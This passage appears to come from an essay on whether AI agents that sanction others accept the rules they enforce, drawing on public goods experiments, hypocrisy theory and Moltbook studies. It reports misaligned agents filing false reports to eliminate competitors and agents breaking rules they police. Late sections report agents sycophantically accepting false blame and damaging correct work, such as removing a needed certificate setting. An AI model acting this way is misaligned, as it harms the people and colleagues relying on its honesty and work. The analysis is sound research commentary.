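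The two groups cast the same vote, but they differ on Hart's test. Participants who felt shown up objected, if anything, to a standard they expected others to apply to them, rather than to a deviation. Participants who thought someone had broken a rule treated giving too much as a deviation and as the reason for expulsion, which is what Hart says people do when they accept a rule. That rule might be that everyone gives about the same. Herrmann and colleagues similarly suggest that a wish for everyone to behave alike could lead people to punish both contributors and free riders.

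The stated reasons need some caution. Some participants may have felt that others were making them look bad but complained about rule-breaking instead, because that is a more respectable complaint.

Finally, the punisher may have made a mistake. A student who misread the screen and thought a contributor had given nothing would still be enforcing a norm of contributing, like the enforcer that docks a colleague whose label the software lost. This should be rare, because the game shows everyone's contributions. If a student instead thought deduction points were a reward, the points would not be a sanction.

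So when someone punishes a full contributor, knowing what that person gave and what the points do, the punishment shows that the punisher accepts a rule only if it enforces a norm other than contributing. Even then, it is no evidence that the punisher accepts the norm of contributing. As with the busy-hour rule, an observer who never considers the other norm will probably think the punisher is spiteful.

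### How to recognise a different norm

Someone who thinks everybody should give about 10 tokens ought to punish a player who gives nothing as well as one who gives 20. A person who punishes only those who give more than 10 is more likely to be resentful or competitive. A better test is to vary how much the group gives. If the other players all start giving 20, a person who enforces "give what the rest of us give" should stop punishing contributions of 20 and start punishing contributions of 10.

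Changes to the game can also separate the motives. Revenge cannot explain punishment in the first round, when there is nothing to avenge. If each punishment point is changed to take one token from both the punisher and the target, punishing no longer improves the punisher's position relative to the target, and competitive punishment should disappear. Some norm enforcement might remain, but less of it, because each point would hurt offenders less.

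An experimenter can also ask the players what they think people ought to give, as Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) did with language-model agents in *Behavior is Not Enough*. Twelve agents played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four, with 10 tokens each per round. After each round, the agents privately reported which contribution they thought was typical and which was socially acceptable, or that they had no clear view of what was acceptable. If an agent that punishes high contributors had already reported that 5 tokens was the acceptable amount and that more was not, it would be much more plausible that the agent was enforcing a different norm.

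Asking the question changes the agents' behaviour. The agents saw their earlier answers when they next chose a contribution, and in all four models tested, agents that had to answer contributed between 0.58 and 1.39 tokens more. An experimenter could avoid this by asking a separate copy of the agent that takes no further part in the game.

### The targeting slope

The targeting slope summarises whom the members of a group punish. It is the change in punishment received for each extra token the target contributed. Suppose three players contribute 20, 10 and 0 tokens and receive 6, 3 and 0 points. The average contribution is 10 and the average punishment is 3. To find the slope, multiply each player's distance from the average contribution by the same player's distance from the average punishment, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the squared distances from the average contribution:

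slope = [(10 × 3) + (0 × 0) + (−10 × −3)] / [10² + 0² + (−10)²] = 60 / 200 = 0.3.

Each extra token contributed brings 0.3 more punishment points, so this group punishes its cooperators. If the players receive 0, 3 and 6 points instead, the slope is −0.3 and free riders get the most punishment.

The slope does not show why a player punishes. A slope of +0.3 could come from revenge on presumed punishers, competition, resentment, a norm against standing out, or a mistaken belief that the points were prizes. A slope of −0.3 leaves the motive just as unclear, because free riders earn the most in this game and envy alone would lead a player to punish them.

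A slope near zero is the hardest to interpret. If the three players receive 3, 0 and 3 points, the calculation gives

[(10 × 1) + (0 × −2) + (−10 × 1)] / 200 = 0,

although someone is punishing every departure from 10 and nothing else. A group that punished nobody, or punished at random, could have the same slope. If everyone contributes 20, the slope does not exist, because the denominator is zero, even though all the punishment in that group is antisocial by Herrmann and colleagues' definition. An observer should look at the individual contributions and points before trusting the summary.

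### Punishment by Qwen 2.5 models

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, by the independent researcher Po Han Teo, reports targeting slopes for language models. Teo had groups of four agents play Herrmann and colleagues' game. The agents ran on Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models differ mainly in size, from 0.5 billion (0.5B) to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

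| Model size | Slope in the first round | Slope over all ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 1.5B | 1.41 | 0.62 |
| 3B | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 7B | −0.54 | 0.54 |
| 14B | 1.04 | 0.41 |
| 32B | −0.30 | −0.25 |

Over all ten rounds, the 1.5B, 7B and 14B models gave more punishment to players who contributed more. A slope of 0.62 means that a player who gave 20 tokens would receive about 12 more punishment points than one who gave nothing. The 32B model tended to punish low contributors more.

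The punishment stage did not help any of the models cooperate. At every model size, final-round contributions were 0.25 to 2.32 tokens lower with punishment than without it, whereas Teo estimates that punishment raises human contributions by about 12 tokens. Even the 32B model, which mostly punished the right targets, contributed slightly less when punishment was available.

Teo argues that the antisocial punishment was not retaliation, because how much punishment an agent received hardly predicted how much it dealt out in the next round (the correlation ranged from −0.13 at 7B to 0.12 at 14B). Teo concludes that the agents target conspicuous contributors reflexively from the start, before there is any history to respond to. The first-round slopes at 1.5B and 14B fit this conclusion. At 7B, however, the first-round slope is −0.54, so these agents began by punishing low contributors, and the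 antisocial pattern emerged only later, probably because of something that happened during the game.

The correlation is also a limited test of revenge because it compares only total punishment received and dealt. An agent that always spent ten points on punishment, but moved them to the high contributors after someone punished it, could be as vengeful as any student and show no correlation. Herrmann and colleagues used a more specific test, which related punishment received to later *antisocial* punishment.

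Some of the zeros in the punishment data are missing answers, because the agents answered in free text and Teo's software recorded a zero when it could not extract a number. Teo considers the slope and the correlation largely unaffected because they are relative measures. But if half the answers had been unreadable at random, a true slope of 0.3 would have been measured as 0.15, and real retaliation would also have looked weaker. If unreadable answers were more common for some contributions than for others, they could have distorted the slope in either direction.

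Teo also tested whether the sanction's name matters, by calling it a punishment, a deduction, a fee or points while keeping its cost and effect the same. Harsher words did not consistently lower contributions. At three of the four model sizes tested, agents gave the most in the final round when the prompt said "punishment". Teo infers that the sanction's cost depressed cooperation, not the connotations of the word. But the wording sometimes made a large difference that the cost cannot explain, since the cost was identical. The 14B agents gave 10.7 tokens when the prompt said "punishment" and 5.9 when it said "points".

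The targeting slope also changed considerably with the wording, and Teo treats the antisocial pattern as a secondary observation that needs replication. That seems right, because it would be odd for a commitment to a norm against generosity to appear at 1.5B, disappear at 3B, return at 7B and 14B, and reverse at 32B. Teo's prompts also did not include any rule about how much to contribute.

A simpler explanation is that the smaller models were echoing numbers. The prompt lists each member's contribution, and the model must then give a number for each member, so a weak model might write larger numbers beside larger contributions. One could check by listing the tokens each member kept instead. If the slope changed sign, the model would be copying a pattern in the prompt, and its sanctions would not be evidence about whether it accepts a norm.

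### Newer models and other sanctions

Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024, and results from one older family may not hold for others. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran the game with twelve small open-weight models, some newer than Qwen 2.5. In four of the nine models where the comparison was possible, final-round contributions fell when punishment was available, by up to 53% of the endowment. Contributions tended to fall further in models that spent more on punishment. Two Qwen3 models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

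Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents respond to punishment in the opposite way to people. Herrmann and colleagues' results suggest that the agents may instead have been punishing the wrong players. Total spending doesn't show which explanation is right, because a group that punishes its contributors may spend as much as a group that reacts badly to fair punishment.

Punishment sometimes sustains cooperation among language-model agents. In one run from *Bias Cascade* (2026), contributions without punishment fell from 46% of the endowment to nothing over five rounds. With punishment, they rose from 49% to 56% and stayed there, and the agents did not need to punish again after the start.

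Many models reward more often than they punish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents spend tokens to reward or punish one another. People in a comparable human experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. The models punished between 0 and 0.88 times per reward, and GPT-4o punished so rarely that its ratio rounds to zero. A targeting slope based on so few punishments would be nearly worthless, so an observer would have to look at whom GPT-4o rewarded. But rewarding contributors is weaker evidence that a model accepts the rule, because Hart's test concerns how people respond to deviation.

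Muralidharan and colleagues' agents could express disapproval at no cost by scoring one another between −1 and 1 after each round. On average across four small models, agents who gave less than their groupmates received lower scores. One of the four was Qwen 2.5 at 7B, a size at which Teo found antisocial punishment. The two games differ in too many ways to say why the results differ, but the contrast is another reason not to conclude that the model has a settled norm against generosity.

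The clearest evidence about how newer models choose targets comes from *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, in which agents compete and can report one another for breaking rules. Half the agents in each simulation were misaligned. In one version, the misaligned agents were copies of Qwen3-Next-80B given extra training on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with reporting. The rest were given extra training on good advice and secure code. At first, any report removed its target.

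When the agents were marketing products or competing for chatbot users, a much larger share of the misaligned agents' reports were false. The rule-abiding agents disappeared almost as fast as the rule-breakers. Only misaligned agents wrote in their reasoning about using reports to eliminate competitors. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, also filed mostly false reports in these settings after similar training.

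In a third setting, where the agents shared a fishery, the misaligned Qwen agents' reports were mostly accurate. This is likely because a fishing agent gains most from removing those that take too many fish, whereas a marketing agent gains from removing any competitor. An observer who had seen only the fishery would have concluded that these agents chose their targets well. Self-interest in the fishery would not rule out acceptance, since Hart allows people to accept a rule for selfish reasons. But the same models reported compliant agents where doing so benefited them, which suggests that their reports followed their interests more than the rules.

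To tell these motives apart, an observer needs cases in which the rule-breaker and the convenient target are different agents.

### Wrong targets and missing information

The rule-abiding agents in these simulations sometimes filed inaccurate reports too. One way to deter abuse is to remove any agent whose report a checker rejects, but this punishes an honest mistake as severely as a campaign of false accusations. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* proposes giving each agent a reputation based on its reports so far. In the simplest version, the reputation is

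(2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + false reports),

so an agent starts at 2/3. Ten valid reports and one false one give it 12/14, or 0.86. Ten valid and ten false give it 12/23, or 0.52, which is still fairly high for an agent that is wrong half the time. Another version makes each further false report count for more. If the first counts as three, the second as six and so on, the two agents' reputations are 0.75 and 0.07.

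These scores are a sensible way to decide whose reports to trust, but they do not show why an agent was wrong. An honest agent with a faulty log could file as many false reports as a malicious one, but the two should differ in which compliant agents they accuse. An agent making honest mistakes should accuse those it has incomplete information about, while a competitive agent should accuse those whose punishment would benefit it, and a resentful agent should accuse those with good records.

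The operator could delete labels from the enforcer's copy of the log to test whether it punishes cooperators because it lacks information. Suppose 20 colleagues label everything, the operator deletes the labels of two chosen at random, and the enforcer docks exactly those two. An enforcer that chose two colleagues without regard to the log would have only a 1 in 190 chance of picking that pair. The deductions would be wrong, but they would be good evidence that the enforcer was trying to enforce the labelling rule. If it docked two colleagues whose labels were still in its log, missing information would not explain the choice.

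The same test would expose an enforcer that never opens the log, because deleting labels would not change whom it docks.

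## Consistency across cases and in the agent's own conduct

An enforcer could dock exactly the two colleagues whose labels the operator had deleted and still go easy on a favourite, change its verdict when the log used different words, or leave the labels off its own jobs. An observer can therefore look for three kinds of consistency:

- consistency across offenders, which means treating like breaches alike, whoever commits them;
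- consistency across wordings, which means reaching the same verdict when someone describes the same case differently;
- consistency in its own conduct, which means holding itself to the rule it enforces on others.

### Favourites, moods and wordings

Two breaches are alike only if they don't differ in any relevant way. An enforcer that lets a new colleague off with a warning is still consistent as long as every new colleague gets one. Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, give an example with no such difference. Olivia is enamoured with Paige, and blames herself and everyone else for lying, but never Paige. They contrast her with a man who sometimes blames people for a fault, himself included, and sometimes doesn't, depending on his mood and what else is on his mind. Both blame inconsistently, but only Olivia is disposed to treat one person differently from the rest.

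Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model enforcing a rule may penalise a missing label in one run and overlook it in the next. Suppose it penalises 60% of all missing labels but none of the ten that one colleague left off. If it treated that colleague like the others and decided each case independently, the probability of this would be 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000, so it almost certainly favours that colleague. It may still accept a rule about labels, but one with an exception that the group's rule lacks.

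Consistency across wordings is easier to test in an AI agent than in a human judge, because an operator can give each version of a case to a fresh copy that has not seen the others. The operator might write "label missing" in one log and "no project name recorded" in another. If the enforcer penalizes the colleague in the first case but not the second, it is responding to something besides the breach. The operator has to choose the wordings carefully, because some add information. "Forgot the label", unlike "left off the label", suggests an accident, which an enforcer might reasonably treat more gently.

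### Why the agent's own conduct is a more direct test

Self-criticism is among Hart's signs of acceptance because a fine on a colleague shows little about whether the enforcer holds itself to the rule. The enforcer's response to its own missing labels shows this directly. If it penalizes itself, that also helps to rule out hostility, since a grudge against colleagues would not lead it to do so.

Agents can report others' violations accurately while often breaking the rules themselves. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, the misaligned agents' reports in the fishery were mostly accurate, but these agents broke the rules much more often than the others, even though their prompts told them to follow the rules. These figures are for whole groups, so they don't show that any one agent both overfished and reported overfishing. Still, an observer who looked only at the reports would have overestimated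 how well these agents followed the rules.

### What a hypocrite accepts

Philosophers disagree about why hypocrites lack the "standing" to blame, meaning the right to blame someone who really is guilty. Whether an enforcer has this right is separate from what its sanctions show, but the explanations for why hypocrites lack it involve different views of the hypocrite's attitude to the rule.

Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, holds that hypocrites lack commitment to the values they invoke. He describes three shop owners who are furious at a shoplifter. Simon shoplifts from other shops himself. Sebastian has tried to, but each time his car broke down or the shop was closed. Samuel has never tried, but only because he has no car and there are no suitable shops within walking distance. Todd thinks all three equally lack the standing to blame the thief, because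 only luck separates them. On his account, Simon lacks standing because he is not concerned about theft, and his own thefts matter because they are a sign of this.

Fritz and Miller explain the hypocrite's fault differently. They define a hypocrite as someone who is guilty of breaking a norm and is disposed to blame others, but not himself, for breaking it, with nothing to justify the difference. They argue that someone with this disposition implicitly rejects the idea that moral norms apply to everyone equally, and so rejects the equality of persons. Because that equality gives each of us the right to blame others, the hypocrite forfeits the right. The argument doesn't require him to be indifferent to the norm. He might care a great deal about honest exams and still make an exception for himself.

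Suppose the enforcer leaves the labels off a fifth of its own jobs, says nothing about it, and docks every colleague who does the same. On Todd's account, it is not really committed to whatever makes labels worth having, so something else must explain its deductions. On Fritz and Miller's account, it may sincerely want jobs to be labeled but consider itself exempt. In Baurmann's terms, such an enforcer has the enforcement preference without the compliance preference. Either way, it does not accept the rule in Hart's sense. The difference still matters to its colleagues, because an enforcer that merely exempts itself will probably keep policing labels when nobody rewards it.

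Todd objects that Fritz and Miller's account applies only to people who have actually broken the norm, so it doesn't cover Sebastian and Samuel, who haven't. The objection matters for AI agents because many of them never get the chance to break the rules they enforce. An enforcer that runs no jobs of its own has a perfect record on labels, and so does one whose software adds them automatically. To learn anything from such an agent's conduct, an operator would have to give it jobs to run and make labelling them take some time.

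### An agent that admits its breaches

Now suppose the enforcer still leaves the labels off a fifth of its jobs, but admits it each time, says it ought to have added them, and continues to dock its colleagues. Fritz and Miller discuss a similar case in which Nina sincerely believes that lying is wrong and feels awful whenever she lies, but keeps lying from weakness of will. They conclude that she would not be a hypocrite if she blamed someone else for lying, because she blames herself in the same way. They add that frequent breaches are still some reason to suspect that a person does not really feel guilty.

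The evidence is mixed on whether the enforcer is committed to the rule, which is the test in Todd's account. The admissions suggest that it is, but the unlabelled jobs suggest that it isn't. *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency* distinguishes hypocrisy from three other reasons people may act against their values: weakness of will, a change of mind, and ignorance for which they are to blame. AI agents have their own versions of these. An agent may fail to act on something it has just correctly reported, as the small model did when it walked into walls, or it may lose the rule from its working memory during a long task.

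An admission from a language model is also weak evidence, since its training text is full of apologies. It would be more convincing if the enforcer fined itself as much as it fines its colleagues, added the missing labels, and left off fewer the following week. The enforcer would then be sincere on both accounts, and on Hart's it would accept the rule, though imperfectly. If it apologised every day and changed nothing, Fritz and Miller's comparison between self-blame and blame of others would be hard to apply, because the enforcer would be fining its colleagues but only apologising for its own omissions.

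*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and Rand, 2017) argues that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal. In its experiments, participants took someone's condemnation of an act as a sign that the person did not do it, and found this more convincing than a direct claim to behave well. They judged hypocrites harshly, but not "honest" hypocrites who admitted to doing what they condemned. Admitting to a different fault did not make the judgments less harsh.

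When the enforcer's colleagues see it dock someone, they will probably make the same inference and expect it to label its own jobs. That expectation is reasonable only if agents that punish a kind of conduct also avoid it themselves.

### Models that cooperate and models that punish

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, measured both in ten models from five families. Each family supplied one model that reasons at length before answering and one that does not. The table gives results from four of their six games, with 100 trials of each:

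- In the prisoner's dilemma, a model can keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who receives double.
- In the public goods game, each of four players contributes 100 points or nothing, and the doubled total is shared equally.
- In second-party punishment, the prompt states that the model has given its partner 50 points and received nothing. The model can pay to take 30 points from the partner.
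- In third-party punishment, the model sees one player take 30 points from another, who loses 50. It can pay to take 30 points from the taker.

| Model | Gives in prisoner's dilemma | Contributes to public good | Punishes as second party | Punishes as third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 20 | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
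| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3 | 2 | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 | 79 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 | 92 | 97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 96 | 93 | 74 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 64 | 96 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning) | 0 | 0 | 57 | 59 |

Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning models cooperate less and punish less. Cooperation was lower with reasoning in all five model families, but punishment was lower across all their punishment games only for the OpenAI, Google and Qwen models. With reasoning, the DeepSeek and Claude models punished less as a second party but more as a third party.

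DeepSeek-R1 resembles Simon the shop owner, though the comparison is less damning than it seems. R1 never cooperated in 200 trials of the first two games, yet it punished 79 times out of 100 when a partner gave it nothing. In the second-party game, the prompt cast R1 as a player who had given, so it was not punishing a fault it had just committed. The third-party game involves taking from someone, and a person can think taking is wrong without thinking that people must give. Each trial was also separate, so R1 could not see its own selfish choices when it decided whether to punish. A better test of hypocrisy would let an agent keep its points in one round and show it another player doing the same in the next.

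The order of the options is another problem. Option A was the cooperative or punishing choice in all four games, so a model with a habit of choosing A would look like a committed cooperator that also enforces the norm. Such a habit could make Gemini 2.0 Flash look more committed to the norm than it is, but it can't explain the results for DeepSeek-V3, which mostly chose B in the first two games and A in the other two. Li and Shirado say that future work should randomise the order.

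o1 seldom cooperated and almost never punished a partner who gave nothing. Its conduct and its sanctions agree with each other, but they agree in suggesting that it did not accept a norm of giving.

A model's own conduct can also vary with the prompt. In another of Li and Shirado's experiments, GPT-4o contributed to the public good in 96% of trials when it answered at once and in 33% when the prompt asked for 15 steps of reasoning. An observer comparing how an agent behaves with how it treats others should measure both under the same prompt.

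### Complying without sanctioning

GPT-4o, by contrast, nearly always cooperated but punished an ungenerous partner only 13 times. It also almost never punished in the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which seven agents played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each per round. Before each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group where nobody could. GPT-4o chose the group with sanctions 97.5% of the time and contributed 13.7 tokens on average. Llama 3.3 70B chose that group 99.6% of the time and contributed 18.7 tokens, about as much as people did in a comparable experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini chose it 28% of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens.

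Joining a group where others could punish them carried little risk for these agents, because they mostly rewarded one another. This weakens joining as evidence of Hart's third sign of acceptance, which is acknowledging that criticism of oneself can be justified. One Llama agent explained that contributing the maximum might influence how others rewarded and punished it, bringing it "additional benefits".

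GPT-4o may have accepted the rule even though it did not punish. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted an agent as a free rider if it contributed five tokens or fewer, and no GPT-4o agent ever did. An agent can be disposed to criticise free riders and never show it if there are none. The agents also could not talk to one another, so they had no milder way to express disapproval than taking three tokens from someone.

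Even an agent that sees a clear breach may have a good reason to stay silent. Todd gives the example of Ian, who keeps interrupting his partner. Ian's friend Julius may rightly think this is wrong but feel that it is not his place to mention it. An AI agent might likewise accept both the labelling rule and a metanorm that leaves enforcement to the operator. OpenAI's rules against acting as an enforcer would encourage this in its models.

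So an agent that complies and never sanctions may or may not accept the rule. An operator could test this by making criticism easy and clearly permitted, for example by asking the agent to review a colleague's unlabelled job. If the agent replied that the job ought to have a label, its earlier silence would be only weak evidence that it doesn't accept the rule. If it kept labelling its own jobs but found nothing to object to in the colleague's, labelling would look more like a habit, as in Hart's example of going to the cinema on Saturdays.

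### Criticism on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network, launched in January 2026, where AI agents write the posts and comments and people can only watch. Researchers can use it to see whether agents criticise one another outside an experiment. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They found that posts containing instructions drew a higher proportion of cautionary replies than other posts, and took this as early evidence that the agents regulate one another.

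Keyword matching identified both the instructions and the cautions. A post counted as containing instructions if it included any listed word or phrase, such as "do", "use", "run", "should" or "how to", and 18.4% of posts did. A comment counted as "norm enforcement" if it contained language such as "unsafe", "risky" or "against rules".

This method can't show that an agent applied a rule, because it identifies neither a rule nor a breach. The post "You should never run unsafe code" contains an instruction, so a reply that agreed with it and repeated the word "unsafe" would count as enforcement against it. A reply saying "This isn't risky at all" could count too. Posts with instructions are also more likely to be about software, where words like "unsafe" come up anyway. A test of consistency would compare replies to pairs of posts that use the same words, with only one post in each pair recommending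 something dangerous.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence because it starts from a particular kind of conduct. Agents were flooding Moltbook with posts that created and traded a token, each containing a fixed code that software could recognise. These posts made up 96% of all new posts on 9 February. In 160 communities unrelated to such tokens, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the flood in ordinary language. A language model classified 305 of them as complaints, including one that called the flood "spam". Complaints appeared even in communities that the token posts had never reached.

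Feng and colleagues conclude that the agents actively uphold shared norms, but a complaint about clutter need not appeal to a rule. Moltbook's own instructions did not forbid cryptocurrency promotion until 14 February, and then only in the main community, so earlier complaints could not have been about breaking that rule. They might have expressed a norm the agents already shared, or simply annoyance. The dataset records each agent's full history, so it could help to distinguish the two. If the agents that complained had posted tokens themselves and continued after complaining, their complaints would be poor evidence of a norm. Feng and colleagues do not report whether this happened.

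Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. They found no evidence of agents enforcing community norms. An automated classifier found no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and what they were replying to, and disagreement in only 0.01% of cases. Agents downvoted at most 1,084 comments, although downvoting was the easiest sanction available.

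Zerhoudi and colleagues traced much of the activity to a schedule. Every 30 minutes, each agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and carries out the steps. The researchers compared archived copies of the instructions with what the agents did before and after each change. When Moltbook added an instruction not to post just because some time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%. Moltbook had long advised agents in its general guidance to upvote helpful posts and correct wrong ones, with little effect. After it made upvoting a checklist step, the share of comments with upvotes rose, but only from 4.4% to 4.8% in the four days the researchers could observe.

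The schedule does not explain everything, since some habits, such as a flattering tone, stayed the same through every change. The two larger studies are also easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because 305 complaints would be hard to notice among millions of comments. But the checklist offers an ordinary explanation for a cautionary reply on Moltbook, unrelated to its content, which is that the agent had reached the step that told it to comment on something.

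### Consistency without acceptance

A short program could pass all three tests of consistency, yet nobody would say that it accepts the labelling rule. Every hour, the program looks for jobs with an empty label field and docks the owner one minute. It treats every owner the same, ignores the wording of the log because it reads only the label field, and docks itself if it runs an unlabelled job.

Language models can behave a little like this program. In the game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, o3-mini at its low and medium reasoning settings kept its contribution at around 10 tokens, whatever the other agents did.

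Consistency is therefore evidence against some rival explanations but not others. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the enforcer accepts the rule, is hostile to certain colleagues, or follows a fixed script. The observer puts the probability that the enforcer will be consistent in all three ways over a month at 0.8 if it accepts the rule, since even sincere enforcers slip, 0.1 if it is hostile, and 1 if it follows a script. If the enforcer is consistent, the probability of acceptance rises from 0.33 to 0.8 / 1.9 = 0.42 and that of hostility falls to 0.05, but the script becomes the most likely explanation, at 0.53. If the enforcer is inconsistent, that rules out the script and lowers the probability of acceptance to 0.2 / 1.1 = 0.18.

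An agent can lapse a few times and still accept a rule, as Nina does. But it must respond to breaches, including its own, with some consistency, or it would not be treating deviation as a reason. Consistency alone does not show acceptance, because the script responds consistently without treating anything as a reason.

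## Whether the agent responds to justification

Suppose a colleague tells the scripted program that the colleague's job did have a label, but a fault in the log hid it. The program docks the colleague again an hour later because it reads only the label field. Hart's account of acceptance requires more than this, because people who accept a rule regard their criticism of rule-breakers as justified. It would be strange to regard a penalty as justified without caring whether the justification was true.

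### What an enforcer commits itself to

If the enforcer thinks the labelling rule justifies a deduction, it ought to be able to name the rule and the breach. The colleague can check a claim like "Job 212 had no project name, and jobs must have one", but not one like "you have been uncooperative". Punishers often have another reason to explain themselves. *Victims want to change, not just punish, offenders* (2014) describes experiments in which punishment satisfied victims only if it changed the offender's attitude. Offenders who can't tell what the punishment was for are unlikely to change in the right way.

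The enforcer should also withdraw the deduction if someone shows it that there was no breach. Suppose it reads a backup log, agrees that the label was there, and keeps the deduction anyway. Its original mistake may have been honest, but it is now knowingly penalising a colleague that complied. An observer should treat the refusal much as if the enforcer had read the correct log before imposing the deduction.

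If someone shows that the deduction was excessive, the enforcer should reduce it. This commitment is looser, because the proper amount depends on a metanorm that the enforcer may not share. But if the enforcer agrees that a missing label on a four-second job deserves a one-minute deduction, and still keeps the deduction at a week, something other than the missing label must explain the rest of the penalty.

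### Objections to the penalty and objections to the rule

An enforcer that accepts a rule need not give way to everyone who objects. A docked colleague might say any of the following:

- The label was there, and the logging software lost it.
- The group exempts jobs shorter than five seconds.
- The operator put the enforcer in charge of overnight jobs only, and this job ran at noon.
- Nobody reads the labels, so the rule wastes everyone's time.

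If the colleague is right about the log, the exemption or the enforcer's authority, the group's own rules give the enforcer a reason to cancel the deduction. The complaint that nobody reads the labels may be true, and may be an excellent reason to abolish the rule, but the job still lacked a label. An enforcer may therefore refuse to reconsider the rule simply because it treats the rule as binding, but if it refuses to discuss the log, it is ignoring the justification for its own penalty.

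Raz's idea of exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons, helps to explain why. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, applies the idea to obligations. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and a neighbour then invites you to a delicious brunch. The brunch is a good reason to skip lunch, but the promise excludes it, so you shouldn't act on it. But the promise does not exclude every reason, and an elderly relative's urgent need for help can defeat it even if you have no obligation to help.

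Raz calls the combination of an ordinary reason and an exclusionary reason a protected reason. If you promise to go to lunch, the promise gives you an ordinary reason to go, and an exclusionary reason rules out acting on some of the reasons not to. An obligation can therefore be trivial, and easily defeated by an emergency, yet still rule out reasons that would otherwise have been good enough.

A reason still exists after it has been excluded. In another of Heuer's examples, a parent promises to choose a school based solely on the child's interests, and the best school turns out to be expensive and far away. The fees and the commute are still burdens, and the parent would have been lucky if the best school had been cheap and nearby. But because of the promise, the parent may not reject the school for those reasons.

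The same distinction applies to labels. The labelling rule probably excludes "I was in a hurry" as a reason, since hurry is the usual temptation to leave labels off, but it probably doesn't exclude "The disk was failing and I had to start the backup at once." An enforcer that accepts the rule should at least consider the failing disk, even if nobody wrote down an exception for it. It could also agree with a complaint that nobody reads the labels, pass it to the operator, who can change the rule, and still let the deduction stand.

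Heuer adds that the promise excludes certain reasons for breaking it but no reasons for keeping it, so you may keep it because you would enjoy the lunch. Likewise, a colleague that labels its jobs only to avoid deductions has done what the rule requires, and an enforcer that penalized it for insincerity would be enforcing something other than the rule.

These exclusions apply to the colleague who is deciding whether to add a label. The enforcer's role also limits the reasons it may use. Adams, who defends exclusionary reasons in *Philosophical Studies*, explains them partly through social roles and public policies. We often want a choice to have a certain character, which is possible only if the choice rests on a restricted set of reasons. For example, a deduction can't be impartial if it depends on how useful the colleague is to the enforcer. Adams thinks exclusion limits what can justify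 a choice, whereas Raz thinks it limits what may motivate one.

Critics, including the legal philosopher Michael Moore, doubt that one reason can exclude another. But they can still distinguish an objection to a penalty from an objection to a rule. They might say that the enforcer gives the rule so much weight that ordinary objections to it rarely succeed.

An enforcer sometimes withdraws a penalty after hearing an argument against the rule. If it has changed its mind about the rule, it should stop docking everyone for missing labels and probably stop labelling its own jobs. It would then have given up a rule it may well have accepted before. If it lets off only the colleague that complained and docks the next one as usual, it has probably just given way to pressure.

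### Agents that give way to any objection

Language models often give way to pressure and go along with whatever a user believes or wants, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. If a sycophantic enforcer withdraws a mistaken deduction, it may be responding only to the fact that someone complained, so the withdrawal is hard to interpret.

In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond when someone falsely blames their finished work for a later problem. In each of the 365 tasks, the agent either inherits correct work or completes and checks the work itself, and is then accused. The agent can find records supporting the work, but the facts that would refute the accusation are in an outside system it can't reach. Mao and colleagues hold that the agent should leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. They measured damage by running a fixed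 set of later events on whatever the agent left behind and counting the failures.

The table gives results for six of the 14 models tested in Claude Code, a program that lets a model work with files and run commands.

| Model | Runs in which it at least partly accepted the blame | Runs in which it damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
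| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

In one task, an infrastructure leader blames a website's security certificate setting for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement certificate existed and that removing the setting would cut off secure connections, but removed it anyway. Three other models with the same evidence kept the setting and asked the certificate provider to check.

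The agents' responses depended on who made the accusation as well as on its content. Accusations from someone in authority did more harm than any other pressure in the study, with an average of 36% of later events failing. The agents also used the evidence to resist the accusation about 7 percentage points less often when they had just completed and checked the work themselves than when they had inherited it.

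The rates may not carry over to an enforcer, because these agents were defending files and settings, not penalties. If an enforcer behaves similarly, it may drop a justified deduction because a colleague sounds senior, so its withdrawal of an unjustified one will be weak evidence that it cared about the facts.

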